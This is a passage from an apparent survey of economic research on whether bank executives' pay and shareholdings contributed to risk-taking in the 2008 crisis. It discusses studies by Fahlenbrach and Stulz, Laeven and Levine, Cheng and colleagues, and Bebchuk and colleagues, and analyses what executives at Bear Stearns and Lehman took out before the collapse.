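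The result for options depends on how they are measured. Luo and Song (2012), in *CEO Option Compensation, Risk-taking and the Financial Crisis*, kept the design of the study but replaced vega with the total value of the chief executive's options. By that measure, banks whose chief executives held more options took more risk, were more likely to fail and did worse in the crisis. The relation came entirely from options that could already be exercised, and shareholdings played no role. One reason for the disagreement may be that only 12% of the options in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's sample were out of the money at the end of 2006, with an exercise price above the share price. The rest could be worth a great deal and still have little vega. But their value also reflects how much the share price had risen in the boom, so a large holding of exercisable options may only show that the bank had boomed.

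### Other executives and rescued banks

Fahlenbrach and Stulz repeated the analysis for the four best-paid executives below the chief executive. These executives' incentives had no relation to how the bank did after the usual controls. The negative relation returned when Fahlenbrach and Stulz added up the incentives of all five executives, and they concluded that it came from the chief executive. They had no data on traders or mortgage officers.

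Their other check concerned the 54 banks in the sample that received TARP money. Stakes might have had a different effect at these banks if they were the ones that lost most or mattered most to the financial system. The economists used profits up to September 2008, before the Treasury paid out any money. They found no statistically significant difference between recipients and other banks in how stakes related to profits, and concluded that the relation was the same in both groups. But for return on equity, the coefficient on the dollar incentive was −0.086 at banks that got no TARP money and only about −0.020 at those that did. With so few banks, that gap could be due to chance, but it could also be real. Many of the worst-hit banks, such as Lehman and Washington Mutual, collapsed too early to receive TARP money, but counting them as recipients did not change the results.

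### What chief executives did with their shares in 2007 and 2008

Chief executives with large stakes at the end of 2006 could have sold them before the crisis, so Fahlenbrach and Stulz followed the reported trades of 80 chief executives over the next two years. In most quarters these executives sold about 2% of the shares they had held at the end of 2006, and new grants roughly replaced what they sold. Fewer than half of them traded in any one quarter. Selling was heavier only in the quarter when Lehman went bankrupt, when those who traded sold nearly 10% on average. By then, bank shares had been falling for more than a year.

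An executive can also keep his shares and hedge them, for example with a collar, a contract that limits his losses in exchange for limiting his gains. Since 1996 American executives have had to report such contracts. The economists searched for several kinds and found none, though they mention a debate over whether insiders report all of them.

The chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what the shares had been worth. The median loss was $5.1 million, about two years' pay for the median chief executive. Neither figure includes options, about 70% of which were out of the money by the end.

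The average also understates what some executives lost, because it counts losses only until a chief executive leaves the job. The largest loss listed, $368 million, seems to be Cayne's. The largest shareholding in the sample, worth $894 million, would have lost exactly that much if the share price fell from $152.48 to $89.65, roughly the price of Bear Stearns shares when he stepped down in January 2008. The shares lost most of their remaining value that March.

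The trading figures are also incomplete because they leave out shares that executives sold immediately after exercising options. Mozilo, one of the five largest holders, sold a great deal of stock this way. The SEC, the American securities regulator, alleged that he exercised more than 5.1 million options between November 2006 and August 2007 and sold the shares for nearly $140 million. He sold under plans that scheduled the trades in advance. According to the SEC, when he set up the first plan he knew facts about Countrywide's growing credit risk that investors did not. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that he had amended one plan in February 2007, as subprime losses mounted, and that in most of his more recent trades he exercised options and sold the shares on the same day. In October 2010, he agreed to pay $67.5 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying them (SEC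 2010).

The settled case shows that "chief executives did not sell" is too strong, although one case does not overturn an average over 80 people. The figures could show an executive keeping his shares while he was cashing out his options. Other insiders at the same banks may also have traded differently from their chief executives.

### Why the authors think executives misjudged the risk

Fahlenbrach and Stulz prefer the mistaken-belief explanation. They conclude that chief executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders and for themselves, and that the outcome surprised them. If chief executives had thought their banks' mortgage investments and other exposures were dangerous, those with the largest stakes should have taken on the fewest, because they had the most to lose. Their banks should then have done better, but they did not. Executives who knew the danger would also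 have sold or hedged their shares before the crash.

Bank chief executives' decisions to keep their shares are good evidence that most of them did not expect a collapse. They are weaker evidence that the executives saw no serious risk, because an executive who knowingly gambled would also have kept his shares. As Luo and Song object, someone can fail to see a crisis coming and still know that a very large loss is possible.

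The argument from large stakes leaves out what executives owned outside the bank. For this reason, Bebchuk, in *Lucian Bebchuk's Response on Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis*, and Bhagat and Bolton (2011) emphasize what executives had sold in earlier years.

### Bad results and risky choices

The economists judged banks by how their risks turned out, not by how large those risks had looked in 2006. Stulz himself insisted on this difference when he and Bebchuk debated the study on a World Bank blog in early 2012. In *Executive Compensation*, he wrote that a terrible outcome can follow from a risk with a tiny probability, so the outcome can't show how much risk a bank had taken. He was replying to people who blamed pay for reckless banking, but his point limits his own study too. Because a single crisis hit all 95 banks at once, worse results at banks whose chief executives owned more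 could mean that those banks gambled more, or that they held more of the one kind of asset that happened to collapse.

In other work, Stulz found that pre-crisis measures of risk could be misleading. In *Why did some banks perform better during the credit crisis?*, Stulz (2012) described how he and Andrea Beltratti compared 164 large banks in 31 countries. The banks that later did better had looked closer to default in 2006, by a standard measure, than those that did worse, although they had about 50% more tangible equity relative to their assets.

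If people misjudged which assets were safe, a cautious executive might have done as much harm as a bold one. Stulz points out that banks lost heavily on the top-rated slices of securities built from pools of loans, which almost everyone considered extremely safe. Pay that made executives more cautious could have led them to buy more of these. The argument is sound, but it cannot explain much at an ordinary bank. By Stulz's figures, such securities made up 0.2% of the median American bank's assets in 2006, compared with 5.7% at Citigroup, which is a lot for a bank with little equity.

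### Large stakes as a result of past success

Even a precise relation between stakes and returns would not show that stakes caused the losses. A chief executive gets a large stake by running a large bank for a long time while its shares go up. The regressions controlled for the bank's market value and for how its shares did in 2006, but an executive such as Fuld had built up his stake over more than a decade. A bank that spent that decade in a profitable but fragile business would have left its chief executive with a fortune in shares, and would then have suffered more in the crisis however many shares he owned.

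Some evidence suggests that such differences between banks last. Stulz, Fahlenbrach and Robert Prilmeier compared the crisis with that of 1998, when Russia defaulted and a large hedge fund nearly collapsed. For each percentage point that a large bank's shares had lost in 1998, they lost about one more point in 2007–2008. Banks that did badly both times relied on funding that could disappear quickly. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study of chief executives did not control for results in 1998, so part of the apparent effect of ownership may be due to the business that the bank was in.

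The same pattern would appear if the most confident executives kept the most shares and also pursued their bank's strategy hardest. The stake would then reflect their mistaken belief in the strategy rather than cause the risk.

### Shareholders' interests and everyone else's

The results refute the claim that banks got into trouble because their chief executives had too little invested in them. If that were the cause, the banks whose chief executives owned the most should have done best, and they did not. The results also make it hard to believe that chief executives in general saw the crash coming and escaped it at their shareholders' expense.

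Bebchuk replied that he had never blamed small holdings. He had objected that executives could sell their shares too soon and that their pay depended only on what happened to shareholders, not to bondholders and others who had put money into the bank. Comparing stakes by size tests neither claim. He added that most banks paid their executives in much the same flawed way, so comparing banks is a poor way to learn how much safer one would have been if, for example, it had stopped its executives from selling early.

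The two men disagreed less about creditors than the debate suggested. Stulz distinguished between risk that makes shareholders poorer and risk that makes them richer but endangers the rest of the financial system. In his opening statement, *CEO pay at banks is not to blame for the credit crisis*, he accepted that shareholders might have had reasons to take more risk than was good for the economy. In that case, he argued, shareholders' incentives were at fault, not executive pay. But if so, tying executives' interests more closely to those of shareholders would not protect anyone else from that risk.

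Stulz also argued against the risk-shifting explanation on the grounds that most banks could have borrowed more under the rules and chose not to. Banks that were gambling freely with their creditors' money would presumably have borrowed all they could. But banks may have limited their borrowing to protect their credit ratings, since Fahlenbrach and Stulz note that dealing in derivatives generally requires a high rating.

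Their study can't settle the matter because its results cover only profits and the value of shares, not what creditors or the public lost. Its vega figures leave out what executives could gain from risk through their shares, so the economists acknowledge that they may have understated the incentive to take risks. They also don't report whether large stakes did more harm at banks with little capital, where risk-shifting should have been strongest.

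## Other comparisons of banks: ownership, pay and shareholder pressure

Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 American banks during a single crisis. Researchers who examined other periods and countries mostly found more risk at banks where shareholders had more power, as the option view of equity predicts. They agree much less on whether managers' own shareholdings were related to risk.

### Owner-controlled banks before the crisis

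Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, compared American banks controlled by stockholders with banks controlled by their managers. They expected stockholder-controlled banks to take more risk, and expected the gap to widen when regulators loosened the rules. Between 1979 and 1982, a period of relative deregulation, stockholder-controlled banks took significantly more risk, measured partly by the volatility of their share prices. The evidence comes from one country and four years, so it could not show whether the pattern would hold under other laws.

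Later studies of American banks mostly reached similar conclusions, according to the survey in *The Roles of Corporate Governance in Bank Failures* (Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch, 2016). Anderson and Fraser found more risk in 1987–1989 at banks whose officers and directors owned more shares. Gorton and Rosen found the same for 1984–1990, but the relation was strong when the industry was in trouble and could reverse when it prospered. This roughly fits the idea that shareholders gamble most when they have little equity left to lose.

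Sullivan and Spong's study of 1991–1994 comes closest to testing whether a stake restrains someone when it makes up most of his wealth. They separated hired managers from owners who ran their own banks. Banks whose hired managers held more shares were riskier, though close monitoring by the owners could offset this. Banks run by an owner were safer when he had more of his wealth in the bank. A stake could therefore have opposite effects on two people doing the same job, depending on what else they owned.

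Regulation can also change how an executive's stake affects risk-taking. In *Deregulation, Reregulation, Equity Ownership, and S&L Risk-Taking*, Cebenoyan, Cooperman and Register studied savings and loans, lenders that specialize in home mortgages. They argued that managers who own a lot of stock respond both to the subsidy from deposit insurance and to how heavily regulators penalize risk. The effect of their ownership should then vary between regulatory regimes, and the results supported this.

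### Large shareholders in 48 countries

In *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking* (2008, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2009), Laeven and Levine collected data on up to ten of the largest listed banks in each of 48 countries, at most 296 banks in total. They identified each bank's largest shareholder in 2001 and treated the bank as having no large owner if nobody had at least 10% of the votes. Because people often own banks through other companies, they followed each chain of ownership to calculate the owner's share of the bank's profits. For example, someone who owns half of a company that owns 40% of a bank is entitled to 20% of the bank's profits.

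Their main measure of risk was the z-score, which shows how far a bank is from using up its equity:

z = (average return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

A bank's z-score is the number of standard deviations its return on assets would have to fall below average to wipe out its equity, so a higher score means a safer bank. For example, a bank that earns 1% on its assets in an average year, with equity equal to 7% of assets and a standard deviation of returns of 0.8 percentage points, has a z-score of 10.

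Across the whole sample, banks had a z-score about a third lower when their owner was entitled to 28 percentage points (one standard deviation) more of the profits. In the example, the z-score would fall from 10 to about 6.6. When Laeven and Levine compared banks only with others in the same country, the estimate shrank by about half and was significant only at the 6% level. They found similar results when they measured risk by the volatility of share prices or of earnings.

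The study is mainly about powerful shareholders, who are often not executives. At 35% of the banks, the largest owner was also a senior manager, but managers' and directors' holdings averaged 6%, and in half of the countries they did not exceed 1% at any bank. More than 90% of the American banks in the sample had no large owner. The result therefore has little direct bearing on an American chief executive with 1% of the shares, though it suggests what a more powerful shareholder might want from him.

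Laeven and Levine also looked for signs that very large owners become careful. They had no data on anyone's personal wealth, so they tested whether the relation weakened for larger stakes, and whether it changed when the founder or a descendant sat on one of the bank's boards. They found neither effect. This fits poorly with Sullivan and Spong's finding, although a family that owns 60% of a large bank may also have a fortune elsewhere.

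The effect of regulation depended on who owned the bank. Deposit insurance was associated with more risk only where a large owner had enough power to exploit it. Stricter capital rules were associated with less risk at banks without a large owner, but with more risk at banks with a sufficiently powerful one. Laeven and Levine suggest that owners compensated for the stricter rules by choosing riskier assets. Both findings fit risk-shifting better than mistaken belief, because an owner who failed to see the danger would have no reason to respond to deposit insurance.

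The direction of cause is less certain, since risky banks may end up with large owners because scattered shareholders find them hard to monitor. To address this, Laeven and Levine predicted each bank's ownership from that of other banks in the same country, which a single bank's risk could hardly have influenced. The method fails if some national condition affects both ownership and risk, and Laeven and Levine describe their results as initial and descriptive. The z-score also relies on past swings in profits, so a bank whose gamble fails one year in ten looks safe until that year comes.

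### How risk could lead to higher pay

Critics of bankers' pay usually argue that boards lead chief executives to take risks by offering them large rewards for good results. Cheng and colleagues showed how the same correlation between pay and risk could arise if risk led to higher pay.

In their model, shareholders hire a manager who dislikes both effort and risk. They cannot see how hard he works, so they give him a fraction β of what the firm produces, together with a fixed wage. He will take the job only if his expected pay, T, covers three things:

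T = ū + c(a) + (γ/2)·β²·σ²

Here ū is what he could get elsewhere, c(a) is the cost to him of effort a, γ is how strongly he dislikes risk, and σ² is the variance of the firm's output. The last term compensates him for holding a risky stake and grows with the square of the swings in his wealth.

In a hypothetical example, two firms each offer a manager 1% of the equity. The stake's value has a standard deviation of $10m at the safer firm and $20m at the riskier one. If the manager needs an extra $1m to accept the first stake, he needs an extra $4m to accept the second. An outsider would see the riskier firm paying $3m more and might conclude that the higher pay had made its manager reckless, when it was compensation for the riskier stake.

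A riskier firm could save money by giving its manager a smaller stake. The model shows when it would do so, because the best stake for shareholders is

β = 1 ÷ (1 + γ·σ²·c″(a)/h²)

where c″(a) shows how quickly extra effort becomes more painful, and h is how much each unit of effort adds to output. If only σ² rises, β falls. But if effort is also worth more at riskier firms, the two changes can cancel out. In the simplest version of the model, they cancel exactly when a 10% rise in variance comes with a rise of about 5% in h. Cheng and colleagues think this plausible in finance, where a few specialists can have a great influence on results. Shareholders would then give managers the same stake at risky firms as at safe ones, and pay them more for holding it.

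The model treats the firm's risk as outside the manager's control. It shows that pay and risk can be linked without pay causing risk, but it does not rule out that pay sometimes causes risk.

### Whether the risk came before the pay

Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 349 American banks, brokers and insurers from 1992 to 2008. They averaged the yearly pay of each firm's five best-paid executives, including new grants of shares and options. Larger firms pay more, so they compared each firm's pay with the level expected for its size and line of business.

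A firm that paid more than expected for its size in one year usually did so in the next, with a correlation of 0.70. When the economists sorted firms into five groups from the lowest payers (1) to the highest (5), Bear Stearns and Countrywide averaged 4.9 over the years, the insurer AIG 4.4, Lehman 4.3 and JPMorgan Chase 2.2. The ranking was far from a perfect predictor of which firms would get into serious trouble. Washington Mutual, which failed, averaged 3.1, below Wells Fargo at 3.5.

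They measured risk by the volatility of a firm's shares and by market beta, which shows how strongly a share tends to move with the stock market as a whole. They included beta partly because some firms in effect sell insurance against a crash. Such a firm does well while the market does well and collapses when the market does, and volatility may not reveal this risk before a crash.

| One standard deviation more of | Size-adjusted pay, in standard deviations | Percentage owned by top executives, in standard deviations |
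|---|---|---|
| Beta before the year of the pay | +0.27 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Volatility before the year of the pay | +0.24 | +0.06 (significant at 10%) |
| Beta when the firm was first listed | +0.23 | +0.18 (significant at 5%) |
| Volatility when the firm was first listed | +0.21 | +0.16 (significant at 5%) |

An increase of 0.27 standard deviations amounts to about 18% more pay. The relation also held when the economists left out chief executives, and when they left out the Wall Street dealers or the insurers.

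Measuring risk a year before pay only partly shows which came first, because both change slowly and the earlier risk may itself be the result of even earlier pay. Cheng and colleagues therefore also used risk from each firm's first year on the stock market, which they could measure for 260 firms. That year was 1987 on average, and executive pay in 2005 cannot have caused risk in 1987. Still, a firm might have had aggressive pay and aggressive traders from the beginning, and the pay data do not go back far enough to rule this out.

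The last column of the table, which matters most for the argument about personal stakes, shows no clear relation between ownership and a firm's recent beta. Cheng and colleagues found the same when they measured stakes by dollar value instead of percentage. If large stakes made executives either reckless or careful, one would expect some relation. However, executives did own more at firms that had been risky when first listed, which is another reason to suspect that a bank's line of business explains part of what Fahlenbrach and Stulz found.

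Cheng and colleagues also checked whether effort was worth more at riskier firms, as their model requires. Riskier firms did earn more profit and revenue per dollar of assets. But a bank taking a gamble that usually pays off would also look more productive in most years, and the sample contains many good years and one major crisis. They acknowledge that they may have measured productivity badly.

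Their results on returns fit this pattern of boom and bust. Firms that had paid well for their size in 1992–1994 did well from 1995 to 2000, while firms that had paid well in 1998–2000 did badly from 2001 to 2008. If high pay were a sign of executives enriching themselves at shareholders' expense, high-paying firms should have done badly in both periods. Once the economists accounted for beta, pay no longer predicted returns.

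### What the shareholders wanted

Cheng and colleagues examined whether institutional investors wanted firms to take more risk, which could explain why executives would be paid to bear it. These investors, such as mutual funds and pension funds, own large blocks of shares and can put pressure on managers. They owned more of the riskier firms. One standard deviation more institutional ownership was associated with a beta 0.22 standard deviations higher and size-adjusted pay 0.30 standard deviations higher. Three common measures of weak control over managers had no significant relation to pay or risk. Two were indexes of takeover defenses and other protections, and the third was the proportion of directors who were not independent.

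This is the main statistical support for the shareholder-demand explanation. Reforms after the crisis often aimed to give shareholders more say over pay, on the assumption that shareholders had too little control over managers. If the owners of Bear Stearns had bought its shares because it was risky, giving them more control would not have made it safer. Longer vesting might not have helped much either, since the board could have raised executives' pay to make up for the longer wait.

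Berger and colleagues cite a similar finding by Erkens, Hung and Matos, who examined 296 financial firms in more than 30 countries. Firms with more independent boards and more institutional ownership had lower share returns in 2007–2008.

Neither study observed an investor asking for more risk. Institutions may have bought shares in firms that were already risky, without trying to influence them. They may also have demanded high returns without understanding the risks involved.

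In July 2007 Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". In a 2011 draft of their paper, Cheng and colleagues noted that people often take this to mean that impatient shareholders would have fired him if he had held back. The published paper omits the quotation. Prince did not mention shareholders in the remark, and he could equally have been worried about losing business to other banks. Citigroup was also not an extreme case on the published measure of size-adjusted pay, averaging 3.2 out of 5.

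In the same draft, Cheng and colleagues measured each firm's exposure to the housing market more directly, by how closely its shares moved with the ABX, an index of subprime mortgage security prices. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure had size-adjusted pay 0.33 standard deviations higher, on average. Because the measure is based on share prices, it shows which firms investors treated as exposed, but not when investors recognized the exposure.

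In Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, Cheng said that shareholders wanted so much risk because they expected the government to bail them out. That would be a form of risk-shifting in which taxpayers, rather than creditors, bear the losses. Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation in their study of pay. They also found a link between pay and risk among manufacturers, which could seldom count on a rescue. The link was only about half as strong there, but it shows that risky firms can pay more even without a public guarantee.

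### Whose shares went with bank failure

Berger and colleagues studied bank failures rather than share returns or volatility. They compared 85 American commercial banks that failed during the crisis with 256 that survived to the autumn of 2010. They divided insiders into outside directors, chief executives, other senior managers such as finance and lending chiefs, and lower-level managers, who were mostly vice presidents.

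| Average percentage of the bank's shares owned by | Surviving banks | Failed banks |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Chief executive | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Other senior managers | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Lower-level managers | 2.9 | 16.1 |

All four groups owned more of the banks that failed than of those that survived. After Berger and colleagues controlled for capital, bad loans, local house prices and other factors, the chief executive's shareholding was no longer directly related to failure, but other managers' shareholdings were. Doubling lower-level managers' shareholdings raised the estimated probability of failure by 5.4 percentage points, and doubling those of the other senior managers raised it by 3.9 points. These estimates are very large compared with the sample's average failure probability of 1.38%, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

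Berger and colleagues attribute the difference to reputation. Chief executives and vice presidents both gain from risk through their shares, but a chief executive whose bank fails is publicly vilified, while a vice president can find a similar job elsewhere. The relation was strongest at larger and publicly traded banks, where top managers may find it harder to monitor their subordinates. At banks whose lower-level managers owned more shares, non-lending income was more prone to extreme losses.

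This account is plausible, but other explanations also fit the figures. Lower-level managers' ownership varied widely among failed banks, with an average of 16% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, so a few banks where they owned very large blocks may account for much of the result. A vice president who owns a tenth of a bank may belong to the family that controls it. In that case, the result would be about powerful owners, like Laeven and Levine's, rather than employees with some shares.

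The sample also overrepresents failed banks, covering 34% of all failures but only 6% of survivors, because Berger and colleagues collected much of the ownership data by hand and made more effort for failed banks. They corrected for this statistically, but earlier versions of the study show how much the results can depend on such choices. In one draft, with 249 failed banks and 4,021 others, Berger, Imbierowicz and Rauch (2012) reported that large holdings by chief officers, including the chief executive, made failure substantially less likely. In another draft, from December of that year, they found no direct effect of chief officers' shares. In the published paper, larger holdings by chief officers other than the chief executive made failure more likely. Only the finding on lower-level managers is the same in the December draft and the published paper.

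Options had no consistent relation to failure. At the end of 2006, cash bonuses tended to make up more of the pay of managers below the chief executive at banks that later failed. This gives some support to Alan Blinder's complaint about bonuses. Cheng and colleagues also found that riskier firms paid more of their compensation as bonuses and less as salary, but under their model a firm might do this because it was already risky.

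### Pensions and deferred pay

Inside debt exposes executives to creditors' losses, so it allows a sharper test of risk-shifting than shares do. Van Bekkum (2016) and Bennett, Güntay and Unal (2015) found that American banks whose executives held more inside debt in 2006 were less risky during the crisis.

This is the opposite of what most of these studies found for shares, and it fits the idea that executives' risk-taking depends on whose losses they share. It fits poorly with a pure version of the mistaken-belief explanation, under which executives who saw no danger would also have ignored the threat to their pensions. But reverse causation is possible here too, because a cautious bank may prefer to pay its managers in pensions, and a cautious manager may prefer to work there.

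### Where the findings agree and clash

| Question | Findings | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Do banks with powerful shareholders take more risk? | Saunders and colleagues and Laeven and Levine found that they do. Cheng and colleagues found more institutional ownership at riskier firms. | Broad agreement on the pattern, but not on what causes it |
| Does a larger stake for the chief executive go with a safer bank? | Fahlenbrach and Stulz found lower returns where the dollar incentive was larger. Berger and colleagues found no direct relation to failure in the published paper, after a draft in which chief officers' shares went with fewer failures. | No consistent evidence of greater safety; disagreement about harm |
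| Do other managers' stakes matter? | Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relation for the next four executives. Berger and colleagues found more failures where managers below the chief executive owned more. | Clash, perhaps because the banks and the managers differ |
| Are owners careful when most of their wealth is in the bank? | Sullivan and Spong found safer banks where owner-managers had more of their wealth in them. Laeven and Levine found no sign of caution among the largest owners or founding families. | Clash, but only Sullivan and Spong measured wealth |
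| Did large bonuses go with trouble? | Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no relation after controls for chief executives. Berger and colleagues found one for managers below them. | Compatible, since they concern different people |
| Did pay cause the risk? | Cheng and colleagues found that risk at first listing predicted pay many years later. | No study rules out influence in both directions |

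## What executives at failed banks took out before the collapse

James Cayne and Richard Fuld each lost more than $900 million on paper between early 2007 and the end of their banks, but both had been selling shares and collecting bonuses for years before that. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) used regulatory filings to add up the share sales and bonuses of the two banks' top executives, and concluded that the executives came out ahead over 2000–2008 as a whole. Their study is the main evidence for the cash-out explanation, but it covers only ten people, and how well some of them did depends heavily on the start date chosen.

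### Bonuses and share sales at Bear Stearns and Lehman

At each bank, Bebchuk and colleagues followed the five executives whose pay the bank had to disclose in 2007: the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other highest-paid executives. All ten had held important posts for most or all of the period. The economists left out salaries, which did not depend on results and totaled only $9 million for the Bear Stearns team and $17.5 million for the Lehman team over the period.

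The banks based cash bonuses on recent results. Bear Stearns's pay committee explained the 2006 bonuses by citing record earnings and a rise of about 37% in the share price. The bank paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007. Lehman paid some for that year, and its committee credited the executives with "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls". Neither bank took back earlier bonuses.

Executives received much more from share sales than from bonuses. Bebchuk and colleagues added up each executive's reported sales, subtracted what he had spent on buying shares or exercising options, and added the value of his remaining holdings after the collapse. They then compared this total with the value of his holdings at the start of 2000.

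| $ million, in January 2009 dollars (rounded) | Cayne | Bear Stearns top five | Fuld | Lehman top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 327 | 62 | 164 |
| Net share sales | 289 | 1,106 | 461 | 850 |
| Holdings left after the collapse | 12 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Total received | 388 | 1,462 | 523 | 1,014 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | 360 | 798 | 301 | 601 |
| Difference | +28 | +664 | +222 | +413 |

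Shareholders who bought at the start of 2000 and kept their shares lost most of their money at Bear Stearns and all of it at Lehman.

At Bear Stearns, almost all of the gain went to the four colleagues who ran the bank with Cayne. Together they came out $636 million ahead, and they are much better examples of cashing out than Cayne, whose losses became famous. He sold 2.7 million shares from 2000 to 2007 and still had 5.7 million in 2008. Three of the others sold 5.4 million between them and had only 1.1 million left. The fourth left in 2007 and did not report his holdings the next year.

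Most of the gaps in the data make the gains look smaller than they were. Bebchuk and colleagues counted pay as zero in years when the bank did not have to disclose it. For three Lehman executives, they had to value the initial holdings at a later date, when the share price was higher and the men probably owned more shares. But one simplification makes the gains look larger. Lehman valued its executives' options in 2000 only by how far the share price exceeded the exercise price, and an option is normally worth more than that. Fuld had $106 million of options by this measure, so his starting wealth was higher than estimated and his gain smaller.

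### Selling every year despite a five-year wait

Both banks made executives wait five years before they could sell shares they had received as pay. A rule like this delays a new executive's first sale, but it hardly limited how much these men could sell in a given year, because they had been at their banks so long that another award reached the five-year mark every year.

Lehman's executives could exercise some of their options even sooner. In February 2000 the bank granted options that normally became exercisable after four and a half years. But executives could exercise a third of them early if the share price stayed above $42.50 for 15 of 20 trading days, another third at $47.50, and the rest at $52.50. The shares passed all three prices within the year.

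Fuld sold 12.4 million Lehman shares from 2000 to 2007, more than the 10.9 million he had left. Bebchuk and colleagues calculated that at most $103 million of his proceeds could have come from shares he already owned when Lehman went public in 1994 or bought soon afterwards; most of the rest was pay. These sales contradict a 2009 statement by Floyd Norris, a New York Times columnist, that Fuld never cashed in most of his pay.

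The executives do not seem to have sold to escape the collapse. The Bear Stearns team sold the most stock in 2003, for $318 million, and only $46 million worth in 2006, as the share price approached its peak. The Lehman team sold $167 million worth in 2006 and $116 million worth in 2007. Fuld still held millions of shares when Lehman filed for bankruptcy, and sold nearly three million of them that day for about 20 cents each. The cash-out explanation predicts this pattern, but executives who only wanted to diversify would have sold in much the same way.

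### How the starting date changes the answer

People who say that Cayne and Fuld lost everything measure the losses from their banks' record share prices. Bear Stearns shares peaked at $171.51 on 12 January 2007, when the shares that Cayne later sold for $61 million were worth $963 million. Lehman's peaked at $85.80 three weeks later. People who say that the two men came out ahead count their gains and losses from 2000.

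| Gain or loss, $ million | Cayne | Fuld |
|---|---|---|
| From the 2007 peak, on shares they still held at the end | −902 | −931 |
| From the start of 2000, on shares and options only | −60 | +160 |
| From the start of 2000, with bonuses | +28 | +222 |
| Everything received from 2000 to 2008, with nothing subtracted | +388 | +523 |

Measuring Fuld's gain from 25 January 2000 instead of the end of 1999 would add about $32 million to it, because Lehman's shares fell by a sixth between those dates.

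Measuring from the peak share price is a sensible way to show what Fuld still had to lose in February 2007, when he had $931 million in Lehman shares and a strong reason to want the bank to survive. By then, however, both banks had already made many of the decisions that ruined them, such as going heavily into securities built from loans. Measuring from the peak would also overstate how much caution would have saved him. Shares in both banks had quadrupled since January 2000, perhaps partly because of the risks the banks were taking, and Lehman's shares might never have reached $85.80 if it had been more careful.

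Starting the count in 2000 shows whether executives made money overall, but not whether running a bank recklessly paid them better than running it carefully, because a careful bank would have paid them too. If Lehman's shares had merely kept up with inflation for nine years, Fuld would still have had his $301 million, and more than $222 million in pay over those years would have left him richer than he actually ended up. For Cayne, $28 million would have been enough, which is less than his actual bonuses for 2000, 2001 and 2002. Cayne would almost certainly have done better at a cautious Bear Stearns that survived, but it is unclear whether Fuld would have done better at a cautious Lehman.

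These comparisons rely on hindsight, but an executive's incentives depend on what he could expect when he made his decisions. Lehman's strategy might have succeeded, leaving Fuld with both the money he had taken out and a fortune in shares.

How much an executive had to fear from ruin depended partly on how much money he had already taken out. By the end of 2006, Fuld had taken out about $464 million in bonuses and share sales, roughly half the value of his remaining stake. Cayne had taken out about $300 million, a bit more than a quarter of his. Taxes and spending would have reduced both sums. In the earlier two-plan example, an executive with logarithmic utility was willing to gamble once his other wealth passed about 5% of his stake, and both men were probably far above that level. An executive who disliked losses more strongly became willing only at 50%, which Fuld would barely have reached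 before tax and Cayne would not have reached at all. Cashing out therefore probably made a gamble easier for both men to accept, but whether it changed their minds depends on how much they disliked risk, which nobody has measured. This effect would exist even if investors had priced the bank's shares correctly.

### Incentives that may not have mattered

Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the two banks' pay gave executives a reason to take excessive risks, but they do not claim that it changed any decision. If the executives were so optimistic that they saw no risk, they would have acted the same way under any pay contract. They add that a board need not settle this question before it acts, since an incentive that did no harm in 2006 could still do harm later.

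The finance economist Benjamin Bennett quotes the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official American investigation, which concluded that Lehman failed partly because of problems in its governance, made worse by pay based mainly on short-term profits. The figures on bonuses and share sales are consistent with that conclusion but cannot prove it.

*Executive Pay and the Financial Crisis* (Bebchuk, 2012) opened a debate with Stulz, who agreed that pay had surely affected how executives behaved. But he doubted that anyone had shown that it made the crisis worse, and said that only empirical work could settle whether it had. Evidence from two banks that both collapsed cannot settle this, because it includes no surviving bank for comparison.

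### A bad strategy that investors like

Bhagat and Bolton examined more companies, and began with an example of how cashing out could reward an executive for a strategy he knows to be bad. Each year the strategy has six equally likely results. Five of them are a gain of $500 million and the sixth is a loss of $5 billion. On average the bank loses money:

(5 × 500 − 5,000) ÷ 6 = −$417 million a year

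The executives know this, but investors believe that the bad result would be a loss of only $1 billion. On that belief the strategy looks profitable:

(5 × 500 − 1,000) ÷ 6 = +$250 million a year

The share price therefore rises when the bank adopts the strategy. The first year goes well five times out of six. When it does, the price rises further, and the chief executive, who owns 100 million shares, sells $200 million worth. If the disaster comes later, he loses money on his remaining shares but keeps the $200 million.

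The example depends on investors underestimating the loss while the executive does not. Investors charged little to insure banks' debt in 2005 and 2006, which suggests that they did underestimate banks' risks. Under the mistaken-belief explanation, executives underestimated those risks too. The example assumes they did not, so it cannot settle whether they knew better than investors.

Bhagat and Bolton propose paying bonuses only in shares and options that executives must keep until two to four years after they leave. To let executives spread their wealth a little, boards could allow them to sell 5% to 15% of their holdings each year, up to a limit of $5 million to $10 million. In the example, an executive who faces a five-year wait would have a 40% chance of being able to sell before the disaster. Under their proposal, an executive who runs the bank for ten years and must then wait another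 three would have only a 9% chance.

Rare disasters are harder to deal with. In a footnote, Bhagat and Bolton mention a strategy that each year has a 99% chance of making $500 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. It loses an average of $505 million a year, which is even worse than the first strategy. But the chance of thirteen good years in a row is 88%, so even an executive under their strict rule would probably sell shares at a high price before the loss occurred.

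Bebchuk and colleagues point out that requiring executives to keep their shares until they retire gives them a reason to retire early, especially if they have been successful. They mention letting executives sell about 10% of their holdings each year instead.

### Fourteen large institutions

Bhagat and Bolton collected data on chief executives' trades and cash pay at 14 large institutions. Nine were the firms the Treasury required to take TARP money first, in October 2008. The others were Bear Stearns, Lehman, Countrywide, AIG and Mellon Financial, which had merged with the Bank of New York in 2007.

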